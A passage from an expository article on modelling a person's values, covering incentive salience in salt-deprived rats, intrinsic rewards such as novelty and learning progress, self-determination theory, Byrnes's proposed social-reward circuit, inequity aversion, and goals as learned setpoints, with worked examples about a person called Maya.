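Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used tones instead of levers. When the rats were in their normal state, neurons in the ventral pallidum fired strongly at a tone that signalled sugar but not at one that signalled intense salt. When the rats were short of salt, the neurons fired at least as strongly at the salt tone as at the sugar tone, again before the rats had tasted salt in that state. A rat can't approach or gnaw a tone, so its movements are unlikely to explain the firing.

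These experiments separate wanting from learning, because the lever became attractive although the rats had learned only bad things about it. Zhang and colleagues concede that wanting and liking rose together, so the experiments don't separate those two. The lever alone prompted liking movements in over 80% of the rats. Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that the taste of salt normally pushes the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its usual level, but excites them strongly during a salt shortage. The paper describes this switch from punishment to reward as unique to salt, as far as its authors know, so a builder shouldn't assume that Maya's other dislikes could reverse in the same way.

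### Why multiplication cannot reverse a dislike

Multiplying a learned value by a positive kappa can't change its sign. If the salt lever has a learned value of −1.3 and kappa rises to 5, multiplication gives −6.5, so the rat should flee from the lever even faster. The additive form gives −1.3 + log 5, or about 0.3, which makes the lever mildly attractive.

A negative kappa would also reverse the sign, but it would reverse the order of preference too. Suppose a moderately salty solution is worth −0.5 to a rat and a very salty one −2. Multiplying both by −1 gives 0.5 and 2, so the rat would now prefer the very salty one. Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because the best of several bad options usually stays the best when all of them improve. Adding log 20 (about 3) instead gives 2.5 and 1, which keeps the order.

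The additive form works, but the modeller has to know whether the animal's reaction will reverse before deciding which equation to use. Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, avoid this by giving each solution several attributes and multiplying each by its own bodily need:

$$\tilde r = \kappa_{\text{Na}}\, r_{\text{Na}} + \kappa_h\, r_h$$

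Here $r_{\text{Na}}$ is how much salt the solution supplies, and $r_h$ is the harm from taking in too much. In the example, the moderate solution scores 0.5 for salt and 0 for harm, and the strong one scores 1 for salt and −1 for harm. The need to avoid harm, $\kappa_h$, stays at 2.

| Need for salt, $\kappa_{\text{Na}}$ | Moderate solution | Strong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
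| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The strong solution becomes attractive when the need reaches 3, but the rat still prefers the moderate one. Above 4 the preference reverses, which has not been observed in rats. Smith and Read reply that a living body probably couldn't reach so great a need. This is possible, but they don't measure the limit. A later version, in *Modeling incentive salience in Pavlovian learning more parsimoniously* (2022), predicted the results in two datasets as well as the original model did, so the choice between them depends on simplicity.

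For a bodily need, the builder may not need a separate kappa. The drive equation already makes salt punishing to a body at its setpoint and rewarding to one below it, and the *Reward Bases* model can apply the same change to learned cues. But Maya's tension is not a shortage of anything in the cigarette, and amphetamine does not make a rat short of anything in sugar, so a model of their effects needs an extra term.

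### Planning as an alternative explanation

A rat that could plan might behave the same way. If it knew that the lever comes before salt and that its body now needs salt, it could work out that the lever predicts something good. Zhang and colleagues accept that a planner that looked far enough ahead might revalue the lever before tasting anything, but they doubt that this explains the rats' behaviour. Pressing the lever had never produced salt, so a planner had no reason to gnaw it. In the sugar experiments, the urge to press also faded as soon as the cue disappeared, although the drug was still active. A planner that had worked out how good sugar was should have kept pressing.

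Rats also fail at some tasks that planning should make easy. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever.

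Failures like this are not decisive. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues suggested that a planning system may hold only an uncertain estimate of the new value, so habits control behaviour until the animal tastes the reward again. But Dayan and Berridge point out that rats without a neocortex can still adjust to a new salt appetite, so any planning must be simple enough for the rest of the brain to do.

Dayan and Berridge take a position between the two. Only the salt lever became attractive, so the rats must have predicted saltiness in particular, which they couldn't have done from a stored number for "bad". Kappa depends on the same information, because the brain has to know which reward is coming before it can apply the right factor. Dayan and Berridge therefore treat the equation as a description of the result that doesn't specify a mechanism, and as a shortcut that computes one step ahead and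 uses stored values after that.

Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem predicts the arrival of salt, and that an innate circuit in the steering subsystem responds favourably if the body is short of it. He suggests that such specific predictions fade over a few seconds or a few intervening steps. The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, but the thirsty rats would have had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In a related experiment, rats trained while hungry kept pressing a food lever when they were full, but rarely went on to open the flap. The smell of food behind the flap might explain this, although a later study also found that the pursuit of distant rewards depended more on previous tasting.

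For Maya's model, a one-step kappa seems reasonable when a packet of cigarettes is within reach, but modelling a trip to the shop to buy them would require a theory of planning.

### What a model loses without the distinction

Economists and psychologists describe related differences as kinds of utility. Berridge and Aldridge use four: predicted, decision, experienced and remembered. Wanting is a form of decision utility, the weight an option has when a person chooses. Maya's cigarette on a tense evening has a decision utility of 6 and an experienced utility of 1. An observer who infers her values from her choices alone learns only about decision utility.

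Suppose she chooses between the cigarette and the call every evening, and is tense on half of those evenings. She smokes when she is tense and phones when she is calm. A model with one fixed value for each option can match her overall record by giving the cigarette the same value as the call, 3, and predicting a 50% chance of smoking every evening. It could not predict which evenings she smokes, because it leaves out her tension. It would also overstate her pleasure from smoking by a factor of three, and so exaggerate how much enjoyment she would lose by quitting.

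The fixed-value model would also lead to bad advice about the packet. If Maya puts it in a drawer, her cigarettes are as available as before and taste the same, so the model predicts no change in how much she wants one. The kappa model predicts that she will want one much less while the packet is out of sight. An AI system deciding whether to hide the packet or remind her where it is would need to know this, regardless of whether it should serve her wanting or her liking.

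Adding kappa helps only if the builder can estimate it separately from the choice it is meant to explain. A pull of 6 could come from a learned value of 2 and a kappa of 3, or from a learned value of 6 and a kappa of 1. If the builder can pick a new kappa every evening, the model can fit anything Maya does. Recording how tense she is before she sees the packet, and how long ago she last smoked, would let the builder set kappa before she chooses, so the model's prediction could turn out to be wrong.

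## Adding rewards that are not bodily: curiosity, competence and other people

Once Maya has eaten and smoked, a reward function based only on bodily needs gives her no reason to play the piano or ring a friend. Explaining either action requires rewards that don't depend on the state of her body and are defined as precisely as the drive equation defines hunger. The childhood play simulation showed that selection can favour a reward for exploring, but that reward applied only to boxes. Researchers have proposed several more general rewards.

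### Novelty, information and learning progress

Novelty is the easiest to define. If $N(s)$ is the number of times a person has been in situation $s$, one common formula is

$$r_{\text{novelty}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

A piece of music gives Maya a reward of 1 the first time she plays it, 0.2 the twenty-fifth time and 0.1 the hundredth. The formula fails when something is always new but never worth seeing. Each frame of static on an untuned television differs from every earlier one, so $N(s)$ is always 1, and an agent that sought novelty could watch it for ever. Machine-learning researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Agents that seek prediction errors have it too. In *End-to-End Autonomous Exploration with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Intrinsic Motivation* (2021), a patch of random pixels in view stalled the exploration of such agents.

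People seem to have a version of the same weakness. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed how 57 people navigated 58 linked images by clicking on one of three discs below each. Participants had to reach a prize five times. They knew that there were prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the correct route always led each person to the same one. Partway along the route, one disc led to a region of 50 images, where two of the three discs brought up another of the 50 at random. People whose route led to the 2-franc prize kept returning to this region, and they searched for as long in the fifth round as in the second. Some people who had already found the 4-franc prize also went back in, although they had nothing to gain. Afterwards, 30 of the 57 could draw the whole route, so people weren't returning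 to the region simply because they were lost.

An agent that sought information would have lost interest in the random images. Its reward is the amount by which an observation changes its beliefs:

$$r_{\text{information}} = \sum_h p_{\text{after}}(h)\,\log_2 \frac{p_{\text{after}}(h)}{p_{\text{before}}(h)}$$

Here $h$ runs over the possibilities, and the $p$'s are their probabilities before and after the observation. If Maya thinks her piece is equally likely to be in G major or E minor, looking it up gives her 1 bit. If she was already 90% sure and turns out to be right, she gets 0.15 bits. When the possibilities are theories about how the world works, television static soon yields no bits, because one more random frame doesn't change what anyone believes about how televisions work. The weakness of this reward is that it doesn't depend on what the information is about. Finding out which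 of 1,024 strangers left an umbrella on a train would give Maya 10 bits, ten times as much as learning the key of her piece.

Learning progress rewards improvement. With $e$ for the number of errors and $w$ for how much the person values getting better,

$$r_{\text{progress}} = w\,(e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{now}})$$

Suppose Maya makes 20 errors in her first run through a nocturne tonight and 14 in her last. With a weight of 0.5, the practice is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3. She gets this reward tonight, so we no longer have to assume that she is patient enough to work for a benefit months away. This reward also explains how practice can be both worthwhile and a little dull, because she can still improve at a piece she has played a hundred times, even though it has almost no novelty left.

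The same quantity can help a learner decide what to practise. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, describe a program called CURIOUS that learns to move cubes with a robotic arm. It chooses among $N$ kinds of task with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

where $LP_i$ is recent progress on task $i$ and $\varepsilon$ is the share of choices left to chance. If Maya chose among four pieces in this way, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the result would be:

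| Piece | Errors before and now | Progress | Chance of practising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | 20, 14 | 6 | 65% |
| Neglected sonata | 8, 10 | −2 | 25% |
| Mastered waltz | 0, 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Concerto far beyond her | 60, 60 | 0 | 5% |

The formula ignores the sign of progress, so the program returns to skills it is forgetting. That is sensible for choosing what to practise, but if Maya's reward used the same formula, she would be rewarded for getting worse. Her model should therefore keep the sign.

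Learning progress can't assign a value to a piece Maya has never tried, and it disappears on a plateau, where a learner may work for weeks before improving again. People also don't always choose as it predicts. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search space* (2014), people free to choose among games moved gradually from easier to harder ones and repeated games as if practising, but they also tended to try the hardest games even when these far exceeded their skill.

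### Which of these rewards people follow

Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four models to their participants' clicks, and a novelty-seeking model best fitted most participants. It predicted over 40% of individual choices in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. An information-seeking model came second. An earlier experiment, reported in *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), also favoured novelty.

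These results may reflect the task as much as the people. The participants were searching for a prize, and going where you haven't been is a reasonable way to search. *Novelty is not surprise* suggests that people who had to draw an accurate map might do better to seek uncertainty instead. The fitted model also has about thirty parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues regard it as a summary of behaviour rather than a theory of what goes on in the mind.

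Progress seems to matter more when people are choosing what to learn. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) found that people track their progress when they are free to choose among activities, which can keep them from spending time on something they can't learn. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022) found that people tended to leave an activity when they had stopped making progress, and then chose the next one based on both its novelty and the progress they expected to make. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found both influences in 102 four-year-olds who guessed where cartoon characters were hiding. The children who cared more about progress also learned better. This is only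 modest evidence that the reward is innate, because four-year-olds have had time to discover that learning is useful.

A builder could reasonably give Maya both a novelty term, to get her to open a new score, and a progress term, to keep her working on it. The weights on these terms would have to be set for her individually. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (2024) cites earlier findings that people differ widely in how much they explore.

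### The three needs of self-determination theory

Psychologists usually describe rewards that are not bodily in terms of needs. Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out in 1985, is one of the most influential accounts of why people do an activity for its own sake. In this theory, everyone has three psychological needs: competence (being effective), autonomy (acting by one's own choice) and relatedness (being close to others).

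The best experimental evidence concerns payment. In a typical experiment, people work on an interesting puzzle, some for a reward and some for nothing. The experimenter then leaves them alone and records how long they carry on. Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner combined 128 studies in a 1999 meta-analysis. Rewards for taking part reduced this voluntary work by 0.40 standard deviations and rewards for doing well reduced it by 0.28, while praise increased it by 0.33. To illustrate, if unpaid people carried on for 5 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4, people paid for taking part would carry on for 3.4. Deci and Ryan argue that payment makes people feel controlled, which frustrates their need for autonomy, while praise makes them feel competent. Judy Cameron and colleagues reviewed much of the same evidence and concluded that rewards do harm only in limited circumstances. Neither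 side's analysis tests relatedness.

Adding up rewards doesn't explain why people sometimes do less of an activity after payment stops than they did before it started. Suppose Maya's practice is worth 3 to her, and an aunt pays her enough to make it worth 5. When the aunt stops paying, temporal-difference learning will bring the stored value back down towards 3, but not below it. To make Maya practise less than she did before she was paid, the model needs something else, such as a reward for acting unprompted or a way for her to infer from the payment that practice must be a chore.

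### Which needs have a formula

Of the three needs, Lintunen and colleagues try to formalise only competence. They start with four meanings of competence that an earlier analysis identified in the theory's own texts, and look for a machine learning reward that matches each.

| Meaning of competence | Matching reward | At Maya's piano |
|---|---|---|
| Having an effect | Size of the change an action causes, divided by $\sqrt{N(s)}$ | A key makes a sound, which would please a toddler more than Maya |
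| Using a skill | How clearly the outcome reveals which skill is in use | What she hears is plainly a scale |
| Performing well | Minus the distance from the goal | −14 for 14 remaining errors |
| Growing more capable | Learning progress | 3 for removing 6 errors |

The last two rows can favour different behaviour. The waltz Maya has mastered gets the best possible score for performance and nothing for growth. If her need for competence is a need to perform well, she should play the waltz all evening, and if it is a need to grow, she should work on the nocturne. Saying only that she has a need for competence doesn't predict which piece she will play, because it fits both. However, Lintunen and colleagues find that learning progress matches parts of three of the four meanings, which gives some support to treating competence as one thing. Writing the formulas also exposed some of the theory's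 unstated assumptions, such as that a person can enjoy having an effect only if she can tell her own effects from everything else that happens.

Autonomy has no good counterpart. The nearest candidate is probably empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can control its surroundings and sense that control. If Maya can reliably bring about four distinguishable outcomes tonight, her empowerment is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. Throwing away her cigarettes would reduce this to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, but she might regard it as the freest thing she had done all week. If a teacher ordered her to practise, she could still bring about any of the four outcomes, but she would feel less autonomous. Autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense depends on whether she approves of her reasons for acting, and a model can't represent that until it includes the values she endorses.

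The homeostatic models can partly represent relatedness by including a setpoint for company. A reward that depends on other people's feelings would capture something closer to friendship.

### Does a need explain anything?

Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, argue that needs such as competence are black boxes. Psychologists observe that people explore, practise and seek feedback, and attribute this to a need for competence. But they don't say what the need is or how it produces the behaviour. With hunger, which seems to be the same kind of explanation, the researcher can point to a shortage of food in the body.

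Murayama and Jach accept that a need for competence helps to predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet, so they don't call the theory circular. They object that psychologists can define the need only by the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and so can't clearly separate it from related ideas such as self-esteem. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether satisfying the need improves exam results has to decide whether to hold self-esteem constant. If self-esteem is part of the need, doing so removes some of the effect under study.

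As an alternative, Murayama and Jach describe an agent for which information is rewarding. It notices a gap in its knowledge, estimates what filling the gap would be worth, and looks for the answer. Finding the answer makes similar information more valuable to the agent and reveals further gaps, so it keeps going. An observer would think the agent had a need for mastery, although no part of its program represents one. The model also separates two processes that a need for mastery would combine. The value of information causes exploration, while the cycle of learning and finding new gaps produces years of interest in one subject.

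The journal published 25 commentaries. In *Motivational constructs*, Scarantino (2025) argues that motives are real and have causal power, rather than being interpretations people place on behaviour. *Resurrecting the “black-box” conundrum* (2025) accepts some of the criticism of the field but expresses doubt that Murayama and Jach have dismantled the black box. Other psychologists replied that many theories of motivation already describe specific mechanisms.

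Murayama and Jach concede part of this, since their agent still has an unexplained motive to seek rewarding information. This is less of a problem for someone building a value model, because every reward function has entries that the model takes as given. "Progress on a task is worth 0.5 per error" is a better entry than "competence" because it predicts what Maya will do on a particular evening, and that prediction can be wrong. We can also fairly call the weight $w$ a cause, as Scarantino would presumably want, because changing it would change what Maya does.

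Experiments may also be able to distinguish a need for competence from a reward for learning progress. If people need competence the way they need food, they should seek it more after going without it. Someone who had failed at everything all day would then find an hour of progress at the piano more rewarding than usual. The learning-progress formula has no setpoint, so it doesn't predict this increase.

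### Sympathy and approval as rewards

Steven Byrnes, whose division of the brain into steering and learning subsystems came up earlier, has proposed a circuit that would make other people's feelings rewarding. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024), he is confident about the general ingredients but calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". The version published in May 2026 is still a sketch.

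The circuit has to solve an awkward problem. Maya learns that her friend has had bad news by understanding a text message, and the hypothalamus can't read. Byrnes's proposed solution works as follows:

1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and eye contact, and switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person".
2. The learning subsystem learns to predict this signal, so that eventually the thought of a friend is enough to switch it on.
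3. The signal briefly turns attention away from Maya's own bodily feelings. Any feeling that her cortex represents at that moment is therefore probably one she associates with her friend.
4. Predictors that learned to recognise pleasure and displeasure from Maya's own feelings now respond to her friend's apparent feelings.
5. The steering subsystem turns the result into reward.

A simplified formula for the last step is

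$$r = a \times f \times p$$

where $p$ is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and $a$ is how much is at stake in dealing with that person. Byrnes includes $a$ because people can feel equally warm towards a neighbour and a boss but react much more strongly to the boss's moods.

For Maya's friend, let $a \times f = 1$. Maya's rewards from the call, −1 and then 4, then match her friend's distress and later relief, and sympathy accounts for the call's whole value of 3. If the other person were an enemy with $f = -1$, the same call would give Maya rewards of 1 and then −4.

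Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person's feelings in general | Their feelings while thinking about Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: wanting them to be happy | Approval reward: wanting them to like and admire her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: wanting them to suffer | Provocation reward: wanting to pick a fight |

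On this account, the same circuit also explains the desire for approval. It responds most strongly when somebody turns to Maya, meets her eye or says her name, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. She therefore learns to want people to feel good about her in particular. Someone who barely reacts to a face across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact should care more about approval than about others' welfare. Byrnes predicts that this will be common among thrill-seekers, whose arousal is usually low, but hasn't checked.

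### Reward from an imagined audience

Maya may get some of this reward before she dials. Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how. The genome can specify a detector for a spider in view, but not for one that someone says is behind you. If only the sight of a spider were punishing, people would learn to escape the punishment by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that the brain avoids this by letting the learned prediction of a spider trigger the punishment, so that believing that a spider is there feels bad for as long as the belief lasts.

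A belief about somebody's opinion could act in the same way. When Maya imagines her friend's gratitude, she gets a weak version of the reward for receiving it. Byrnes guesses that this is why some people think about how they look to others thousands of times a day. It would also let approval influence what Maya does alone. If she imagines her friends' disappointment as she reaches for the cigarette, she is punished immediately, even if no one ever finds out. Imagined approval may also be one way people adopt values from others.

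The same mechanism gives Maya a reason not to phone. Thinking about her friend's bad news lowers her reward by 1, and she can avoid that by thinking about something else. Byrnes expects sympathy to cause such avoidance and finds it more puzzling that anyone ever attends to a suffering friend. Approval is part of Byrnes's explanation, because it is pleasant to imagine being seen as kind. Sympathy can also fail if Maya comes to see her friend as an enemy, as unimportant or as actually fine, and she has a motive to believe each of these.

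### The evidence for a social circuit

The most direct evidence comes from isolated mice. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues reported two groups of cells in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus, one active during isolation and the other during reunion with companions. The mice needed touch to satisfy their need for company. If human loneliness works similarly, a phone call may do little to relieve it.

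Byrnes attributes loneliness to a separate circuit, so these cells aren't evidence for sympathy. But they make Byrnes's approach more plausible, since the preoptic area is roughly where Byrnes would look first for the "thinking of a person" signal. A simple setpoint for company may not be enough. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, a review of work on animals, discusses models in which company turns from attractive to unpleasant as isolation continues, whereas under the drive equation it should only become more attractive.

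Researchers can make male mice attack by activating cells in another part of the hypothalamus, according to The Transmitter's *Newly found hypothalamus circuits shape bullying behaviors in mice*. Attacking an enemy is different from finding its suffering rewarding, though, and Byrnes knows of no clear evidence that rats go out of their way to spite each other.

Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that benefited another rat, and freed trapped rats only when they felt friendly towards them. But the rats could have done this without representing another rat's feelings, since they would behave the same way if another rat's happy squeak were an innate reward. This is hard to study in people because, as a researcher at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre points out, the hypothalamus is too small for ordinary brain scans to show readily.

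Nobody has found the circuit, but Byrnes describes how to look for it. Researchers could locate the brainstem's face detector, trace where its output goes, and test each destination as a candidate for the "thinking of a person" signal. A complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain would speed this up.

A single switch between friend and enemy seems too simple. A reader of *Social drives 1* cited research from 1988 in which people felt more threatened by someone's success the closer they were to that person, if the task mattered to them. Maya might be delighted when her friend gets a new job but not when the friend wins a piano competition that Maya also entered. The same reader noted that people can feel compassion for an injured opponent and still want to defeat them. Byrnes could reply that the setting changes quickly with what Maya is attending to. That may be true, but if a builder can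 choose a new $f$ for each moment, the formula will fit any behaviour. The builder needs to measure $f$ independently of the behaviour the formula is supposed to predict.

### Inequity aversion in economics

Economists have studied concern for others without any theory of the brain. Their best-known model, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, assumes that people dislike unequal outcomes. For two people, the utility of person $i$ is

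$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

where $x_i$ is the person's own payoff and $x_j$ is the other's. The weight $\alpha$ measures the dislike of having less than the other person, and $\beta$ the dislike of having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta$ is no larger than $\alpha$ and is below 1. A later meta-analysis by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi put the average $\alpha$ at roughly 0.4 and the average $\beta$ at roughly 0.3.

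Suppose a stranger has 10 francs to divide and offers Maya 2. If she refuses, neither gets anything. With $\alpha = 0.4$, accepting is worth 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.4, so she refuses. She would accept 3, which is worth 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 1.4.

Now suppose Maya has the 10 francs and may give some away. Each franc she gives costs her 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so it changes her utility by $2\beta - 1$ until they have equal amounts. With $\beta = 0.3$ the change is −0.4, and she keeps everything. With $\beta = 0.6$ it is 0.2, and she gives exactly half. The model never predicts that she will give 2 or 3 francs, although plenty of people in such experiments do. A curved penalty for inequality would fix this but add another parameter.

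### Where the two approaches disagree

Fehr and Schmidt's model and Byrnes's circuit make different predictions in several situations:

| Situation | Inequity aversion | Sympathy and approval |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger offers Maya 2 francs of 10 | She refuses if $\alpha$ is above one third | She accepts, unless the offer makes the stranger an enemy |
| A friend is upset and no money is involved | No prediction | She phones |
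| She can find out for free how her choice affects someone | She finds out | She may prefer not to know |
| A friend is watching her choose | No change | She is more generous |

Experiments have tested some of these predictions. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let people choose between two payments for themselves without showing them what another participant would get. They could reveal the other person's payment for free by clicking a button, but nearly half didn't. Someone who only disliked unequal outcomes would have looked. Sally Blount found in 1995 that people accept lower offers from a random device than from a person with a stake in the outcome, which also counts against a model based only on payoffs. Both results fit a circuit that responds to what people attend to and whom they regard as hostile.

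The economic model is better for predicting amounts. It predicts that Maya's minimum offer will be between 2 and 3 francs, and one experiment could prove it wrong. Byrnes's account gives no numbers, so it couldn't have predicted that "nearly half" would look away. It also leaves open whether a fair-minded person would give up money to leave a richer stranger with less when the stranger had done nothing wrong. Inequity aversion allows this if the sacrifice closes enough of the gap. A builder could use the economic formula for dividing money among strangers and the social rewards for decisions involving friends, but adding both in full to one decision would probably count the same concern twice.

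### What the phone call is worth to Maya

Suppose her friend's gratitude, partly imagined in advance, adds 2 for approval to the 3 for sympathy. The call is then worth 5 to Maya, against 3 for the piano. That is more than the cigarette's pull of 2 on a calm evening, but still less than its pull of 6 on a tense one. The gap on a tense evening is now 1 instead of 3, so a slightly smaller kappa would be enough to change what she does.

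The 2 for approval may not belong in the reward function. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* proposes that people come to find approval rewarding through general learning processes and their social surroundings. On this view, Maya learned as a child that the adults who approved of her also fed and comforted her. The paper also explains why evolution would favour a sensitivity to approval. A scolding does much less harm than a poisonous mushroom. It also comes at once, whereas a farmer who learns only from harvests may wait a year to discover a mistake.

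If approval is an innate reward, Maya should keep enjoying praise from people who will never do anything for her. If she learned to value it, praise from those people, at least, should gradually lose its appeal when it leads to nothing. Tonight's total is 5 either way, but someone building the model would need to know which is true to predict how Maya would behave after years among flatterers.

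## Adding goals, moral convictions and cultural values

So far, the only thing in Maya's reward function that counts against the cigarette is the disapproval she imagines from her friends. But people also keep resolutions they have told nobody about. There is no innate reward for being a non-smoker, finishing a crossword or keeping a religious fast, so the model needs an account of how such things come to matter.

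### Goals as setpoints

People have to assign value to what they encounter in nature, because it doesn't come with points as in a video game. An apple has a taste, for example, but the person eating it has to supply its value. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, propose that people do this by extending the drive equation beyond the body. As well as having setpoints for food and water, a person learns setpoints for things like financial stability, physical health and moral worth. Reward is then the reduction in the person's combined distance from all these setpoints, as it was for hunger and thirst.

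Say Maya is 6 units short of the pianist she wants to be and 2 units short of the friend she wants to be. Her straight-line distance from the two goals together is 6.32. An hour's practice that gains her one unit as a pianist reduces that distance by 0.94, which is its reward. A call that gains her one unit as a friend gives a reward of 0.24. If she neglects her friend until she is 6 units short there too, the practice and the call each give a reward of 0.68, so the call is almost three times as rewarding as before.

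Goals also make planning easier. A student choosing a career can't compare every possible future. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that she first decides to become a lawyer, then works back to law school, exams and whether to go out tonight. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) argues that people use substantially different value functions to choose a goal and to pursue it. If so, Maya may weigh the downsides of quitting before she decides to quit, and then attend mainly to her progress.

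The direct evidence is thin. In one experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Their choices depended on the size of each offer and on which animal was short, and activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance. But people earned more by keeping the numbers balanced, so they had a reason to do so even if they had no setpoints of their own. Juechems and Summerfield also cite a 1997 study in which New York taxi drivers tended to go home after earning a fixed amount, even on good days. But in 2015 the economist Henry Farber analysed five years of the city's taxi records and found that most drivers worked longer when they could earn more.

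The theory also has to explain where the setpoints come from. If people choose goals because they are rewarding, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield admit they don't know how people arrive at their goals. They suggest that some goals begin as means to simpler ones, that others come from friends or advertising, and that the process is partly arbitrary. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, accept some of the circularity and suggest it might help explain habits and addiction.

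### Pictures that work as rewards

Whatever their source, goals can quickly change what counts as a reward. In *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020) had people learn by trial and error, with abstract fractal images instead of points as feedback. Participants had seen each image only once, when the experimenters set it as the goal. They still learned from the images, which produced reliable reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. Temporal-difference learning could not have given these images a value in advance, because no reward had followed them.

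People learn less well from goals of this kind than from familiar rewards. In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, Molinaro and Collins asked people to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. Participants pressed the right key 79% of the time when the feedback was points, 76% when it was the same goal image throughout, and 65% when there was a new goal image on every trial. Guessing would have given 33%. Forgetting the goal explains little of the gap, since participants nearly always recognised the goal image when it appeared. Those with a fixed goal image also came to like it more than the other image.

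The participants may not have valued the image for itself. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) separates ends, which people value for their own sake, from means. Someone following an experimenter's instructions may want to feel capable, or to please the experimenter, and treat the image as a sign of success. A model could represent this with a single reward for reaching the active goal and a slot that holds that goal. The slot might hold a fractal for a few seconds or "stop smoking" for months, and the reward function would not need a new term for either.

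Brain scans can't easily settle this, because in most experiments the most rewarding option is also the one people are trying to pick. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value*, separated reward from goal by asking people sometimes for the best option and sometimes for the worst. Choices and brain activity both depended mainly on how well an option fit the goal, though there were separate signals of expected reward. The evidence on subgoals, the steps on the way to a goal, is mixed. Mas-Herrero (2019) notes that early studies found prediction errors for subgoals in the striatum, but that one of the teams later failed to replicate its own result.

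### Goals or the range of options

If reaching a goal is rewarding, an outcome's value should depend on what else was available. Experiments on learning show a strong effect of this kind. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reanalysed one in which 800 people learned about options in pairs. One option paid 10 points a quarter of the time (2.5 on average) and was the worse of its pair. Another paid 1 point three-quarters of the time (0.75 on average) and was the better of its pair. When these two options later appeared together, people chose the one with the higher average only 42% of the time.

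The usual explanation is range rescaling, in which the brain stores each outcome relative to the best and worst in its context:

$$r' = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

Winning 1 point where the possibilities are 0 and 1 then counts as much as winning 10 where they are 0 and 10. Molinaro and Collins propose a mixture instead:

$$r' = \omega\, g + (1-\omega)\, r$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the person got the best option available and 0 if not, and $\omega$ is the weight on reaching that goal.

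They designed an experiment to tell the two apart. Participants learned about two sets of three options, with each set paying about 14, 50 and 86 points. Both sets appeared in full 20 times. In another 20 trials, the middle option of the first set appeared with only the worst option, while the middle option of the second set appeared with only the best. The range is the same in both sets, so range rescaling gives both middle options a value of 0.5. The first middle option was the best available in half of its appearances, and the second never was. Under the goal model, if $\omega$ is 0.5 and payoffs run from 0 to 1, the first is therefore worth 0.5 and the second 0.25.

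People preferred the first middle option over the second 76% of the time. They rated the first at 56 out of 100 and the second at 39, although both had given the same reward. The result held in a second sample of 55 people and in a control study that kept the unavailable options on the screen so that participants would see each set as one context.

| Participants | Share best explained by the goal model | Share best explained by range rescaling |
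|---|---|---|
| 800 | 34% | 19% |
| 60 | 45% | 52% |
| 75, some with schizophrenia | 50% | 39% |
| 50, in the new experiment | 83% | 9% |

Across seven studies, the goal model explained these effects about as well as range rescaling or better, though range rescaling did slightly better in the study with 60 people. For one of the seven studies, Molinaro and Collins had no individual data and could only compare simulations with the published results. The two mechanisms could also operate together.

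An observer can't assume that a value learned in one setting carries over to another. If Maya always practises beside a better pianist, she may come to value her own playing less than its quality warrants, and an observer could mistake this for a lack of interest in music.

### Why simple goals are easier to keep

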